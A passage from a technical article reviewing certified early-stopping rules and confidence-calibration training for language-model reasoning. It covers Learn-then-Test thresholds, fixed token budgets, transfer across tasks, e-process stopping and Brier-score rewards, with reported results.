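The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen question as a loss. The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. With α at 5%, 19 questions without a loss are enough, and 250 questions allow 11 losses. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the loss rate is at most 5% only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. One particular set could produce a threshold with an 8% loss rate.

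*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule to limit false claims in generated text. It assigns a fixed prior probability β to abstaining, and in the idealised form of the adapted rule, the term for the unseen case becomes 1/(β(n + 1)). If β is 0.1 and the limit is 5%, the rule needs at least 199 calibration prompts, even when none leads to a false claim.

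### Certified stopping rules for reasoning

In Thought Calibration, Wu and colleagues trained simple probes on a model's hidden states, averaged the predictions over ten reasoning steps, and used Learn-then-Test to set the stopping threshold on 450 maths and science questions. On 50 held-out questions from the same collection, the three models they tested used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy.

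For limits under 10%, the error rate was close to the chosen limit or below it when the probe predicted whether the current answer matched the final one. The error rate exceeded the limit when the probe predicted whether the answer was correct, which Wu and colleagues attribute to test questions the model could never solve. However, fifty questions are too few to check a strict limit. A rule with a true error rate of 5% would make between zero and five errors on them 96% of the time.

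On three other sets of questions, the savings fell to at most 20%. The probe for matching answers generally stayed within its limit there, but the probe for correctness remained overconfident.

Models also use many tokens on unsolvable questions, because a rule that stops the model only once it is confident may never stop it. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, therefore use two thresholds. The model answers once its confidence exceeds the upper threshold and gives up if its confidence falls below the lower one, which rises as the model uses more tokens. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, the lower threshold added little when three-quarters of the questions were solvable, but saved many tokens when half or fewer were.

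To allow for chance, they add a margin to the error rate measured on n validation questions:

√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. They tested this on 1,011 competition problems, using 50 for validation and repeating the random split 40 times. Without the margin, the error rate on new problems often exceeded the limit. With it, the error rate consistently stayed below.

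The margin is large for small samples. With 50 questions at 95% confidence, it is 0.17, so no threshold can meet a limit below 17%, even with no errors. Meeting a 5% limit would take 600 error-free questions, compared with 59 under an exact test. When Dong and colleagues replaced their exact test with a bound of this kind, the average saving of their learned stopping rule fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

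The two thresholds can also interfere with each other. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If the lower threshold then removes 18 right answers and no wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 10% to about 12%. Wang and colleagues expect this only when the lower threshold works very badly, for example after an extreme change in the questions.

### A fixed budget as the baseline

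The simplest way to save tokens is to cut off every question at the same length. Dong and colleagues certified such fixed budgets with Learn-then-Test and compared them with a learned rule held to the same limit of 5% lost questions. The learned rule reads the model's forced answers, their probabilities, how long the answer has stayed the same, and how often words such as "wait" appear. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

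| Questions | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |

Across all 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Neither lost more than 3.6% of questions on average in any combination. A fixed budget can therefore achieve much of what a learned rule appears to save compared with full reasoning.

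Rules based on a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues certified four of them together, including rules based on confidence and on agreement between successive answers, and these saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes high for wrong answers can meet a 5% limit only with a very cautious threshold, which stops few questions early.

The fixed budget did well on the mixed academic questions because full reasoning got 18–41% of them wrong, depending on the model, and cutting the reasoning short on those questions can't lose a correct answer. On the graduate-level science questions, some correct answers emerged only after 6,000 tokens or more, so a safe fixed budget had to be long for every question.

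The better choice also depends on the permitted loss. In 8 of the 15 combinations, it changed at least once as that limit rose from 5% to 20%. Dong and colleagues suggest certifying both kinds of rule on the operator's own questions and using the cheaper one. This saved 23.7% on average. Certifying both requires a stricter test for each, which raises the minimum number of calibration questions from 59 to 72.

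### When the task changes

These guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by applying each certified rule to the same model's other tasks, which gave 44 pairs of tasks. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs, with worst loss rates of 50.8% and 45.0%, respectively.

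Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, rules calibrated on school arithmetic lost more than a fifth of the questions in competition mathematics. When the new task needed shorter reasoning, the rules rarely broke the limit but wasted tokens. Fixed budgets saved 6.7% of tokens on average in these cases, while a budget calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

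Choosing a new threshold on the new task brought the average loss rate below 5% in all 44 pairs. For the Qwen3 models, the learned rule then saved 23.1% without retraining, compared with 21.1% for the fixed budget, so its ranking of stopping points was still useful on new tasks even though the old threshold wasn't. This didn't hold for the distilled DeepSeek models, where the learned rule saved only 8.2%, compared with 19.4% for the fixed budget.

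An operator can't tell from the system's answers that a stopping threshold has failed, because stopping early hides what full reasoning would have produced. To detect the failure, the operator has to let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. Without this check, the trained probe for Ouro would have failed unnoticed on the unfamiliar questions about social situations.

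Wang and colleagues had better results when they transferred thresholds between competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The error rate stayed within the limit, perhaps because their margin was wide enough to allow for the change. The thresholds transferred less well from short to long reasoning, especially the lower threshold, whose shape depends on the expected length.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (October 2026) reports the broadest test, which used Conformal Thinking's procedure with three models and four sets of mathematics problems. The researchers calibrated a threshold on each of the 12 model and problem-set combinations and applied it to the other 11, for 132 pairs. Transferred thresholds gave substantially lower accuracy for the same number of tokens than thresholds calibrated on the target. In transfers from Qwen3-8B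 on competition problems, often no threshold met a strict limit, and at looser limits the transferred thresholds were too cautious.

### Stopping without calibration data

The same study proposes a rule that needs no calibration questions. It treats each step of reasoning as a bet that the model's answer is becoming more stable. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after t steps has

E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁)(1 + λ₂φ₂)…(1 + λ_tφ_t)

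Here φ is the current stability of the forced answer minus its slow-moving average, and λ is the share of wealth staked, which depends only on earlier steps and can't exceed one half. Stability is the number of successive forced answers that have agreed, up to eight. The model stops and answers when the wealth reaches 1/α. A second bet, on falling stability, determines when it gives up.

For example, if α is 0.1, the model stops when the wealth reaches 10. If stability stays 0.3 above its average and the stake is one half, each step multiplies the wealth by 1.15, so the model stops after 17 steps.

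Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. If betting that stability will be above its average is no better than a fair bet, so that φ averages zero or less at every step, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This limit on false alarms holds however often the program checks.

However, the guarantee covers only drift in the signal, not whether the answer is right. A model that settles steadily on a wrong answer produces the same evidence as one that settles on a right answer. With α at 0.1, 26% of all runs stopped on a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected. With α at 0.01, 13% did. Dong and colleagues kept the same kind of loss below 5%.

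The researchers also derive a bound for signals that do drift upward. The bound is α times the expected final wealth, which they estimated at between 158 and 1,118 for the stopping bet. At α = 0.1, the bound is greater than 1, so it places no limit on the probability. For applications that need a strict limit on errors, they recommend adding a calibration step, which again requires labelled questions.

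The rule did use tokens efficiently. With at most half the tokens of full reasoning, it reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 41.5% for Conformal Thinking's procedure using the same stability signal. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. When neither method could give up on a question, the gap shrank to 2.9 points (56.7% against 53.8%). Conformal Thinking had only 50 validation questions, and the wide margin it uses with so few probably accounts for some of the difference.

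### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of correcting a signal afterwards, developers can reward the model for accurate probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after each answer and trained it with the reward

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

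p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scores can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.31 on average. The attempt would earn more than the deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that using a bounded proper score in the reward, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

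They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
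| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE equal to one minus its accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it always claimed certainty. Adding the Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. On other tasks, the ECE of the model trained with the Brier reward was half that of the base model but seven times higher than on the training task. Its AUROC was 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the others, so the ranking of answers by confidence carried over much better than the calibration did.

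Later results are more mixed. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), changing the weight of the Brier reward traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. The proof describes the best possible outcome of training, which real training may not reach.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a supervised calibration stage before reinforcement learning. That stage alone cut ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on tasks like the training data and from 0.469 to 0.255 on other tasks. But on the other tasks AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding the stage before five reinforcement learning methods improved their average ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both kinds of task.

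All of this training was on models' stated confidence in their answers. A developer could apply the same reward to a closing token or an exit gate by scoring its probability against whether stopping was right, but that would require a label for every possible stopping point.

### Training a model to match a distribution

A model can also learn to assign specified probabilities to its tokens. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 post-trained models to generate random numbers from named distributions. They fine-tuned the models either on exact next-token probabilities or on numbers drawn from the distribution.

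The training covers EOS as well as digits. If the target is a uniform choice from the whole numbers 1 to 10, and the model writes one digit at a time, the right probabilities after "1" are 0.5 for EOS and 0.5 for "0". This is calibration to a specified distribution, much like calibration to a text, and no answer is more correct than another. Baldelli and colleagues did not separately measure the error in EOS probabilities.

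Both methods reduced the error in the sampled numbers, typically by a factor of two to four, on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data. Some of these types, such as a distribution with four separate peaks, were unlike anything in the training data.

The improvement partly carried over to ordinary language. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a random city, animal or food, 8 of the 12 models gave more varied answers. Training on exact probabilities raised Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. When the models had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over the four positions, most balanced the positions better, but training on exact probabilities made 7 of the models produce fewer usable questions.

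Scores on school arithmetic fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one set of probabilities on short answers without reasoning may also have made the models reason less before answering.
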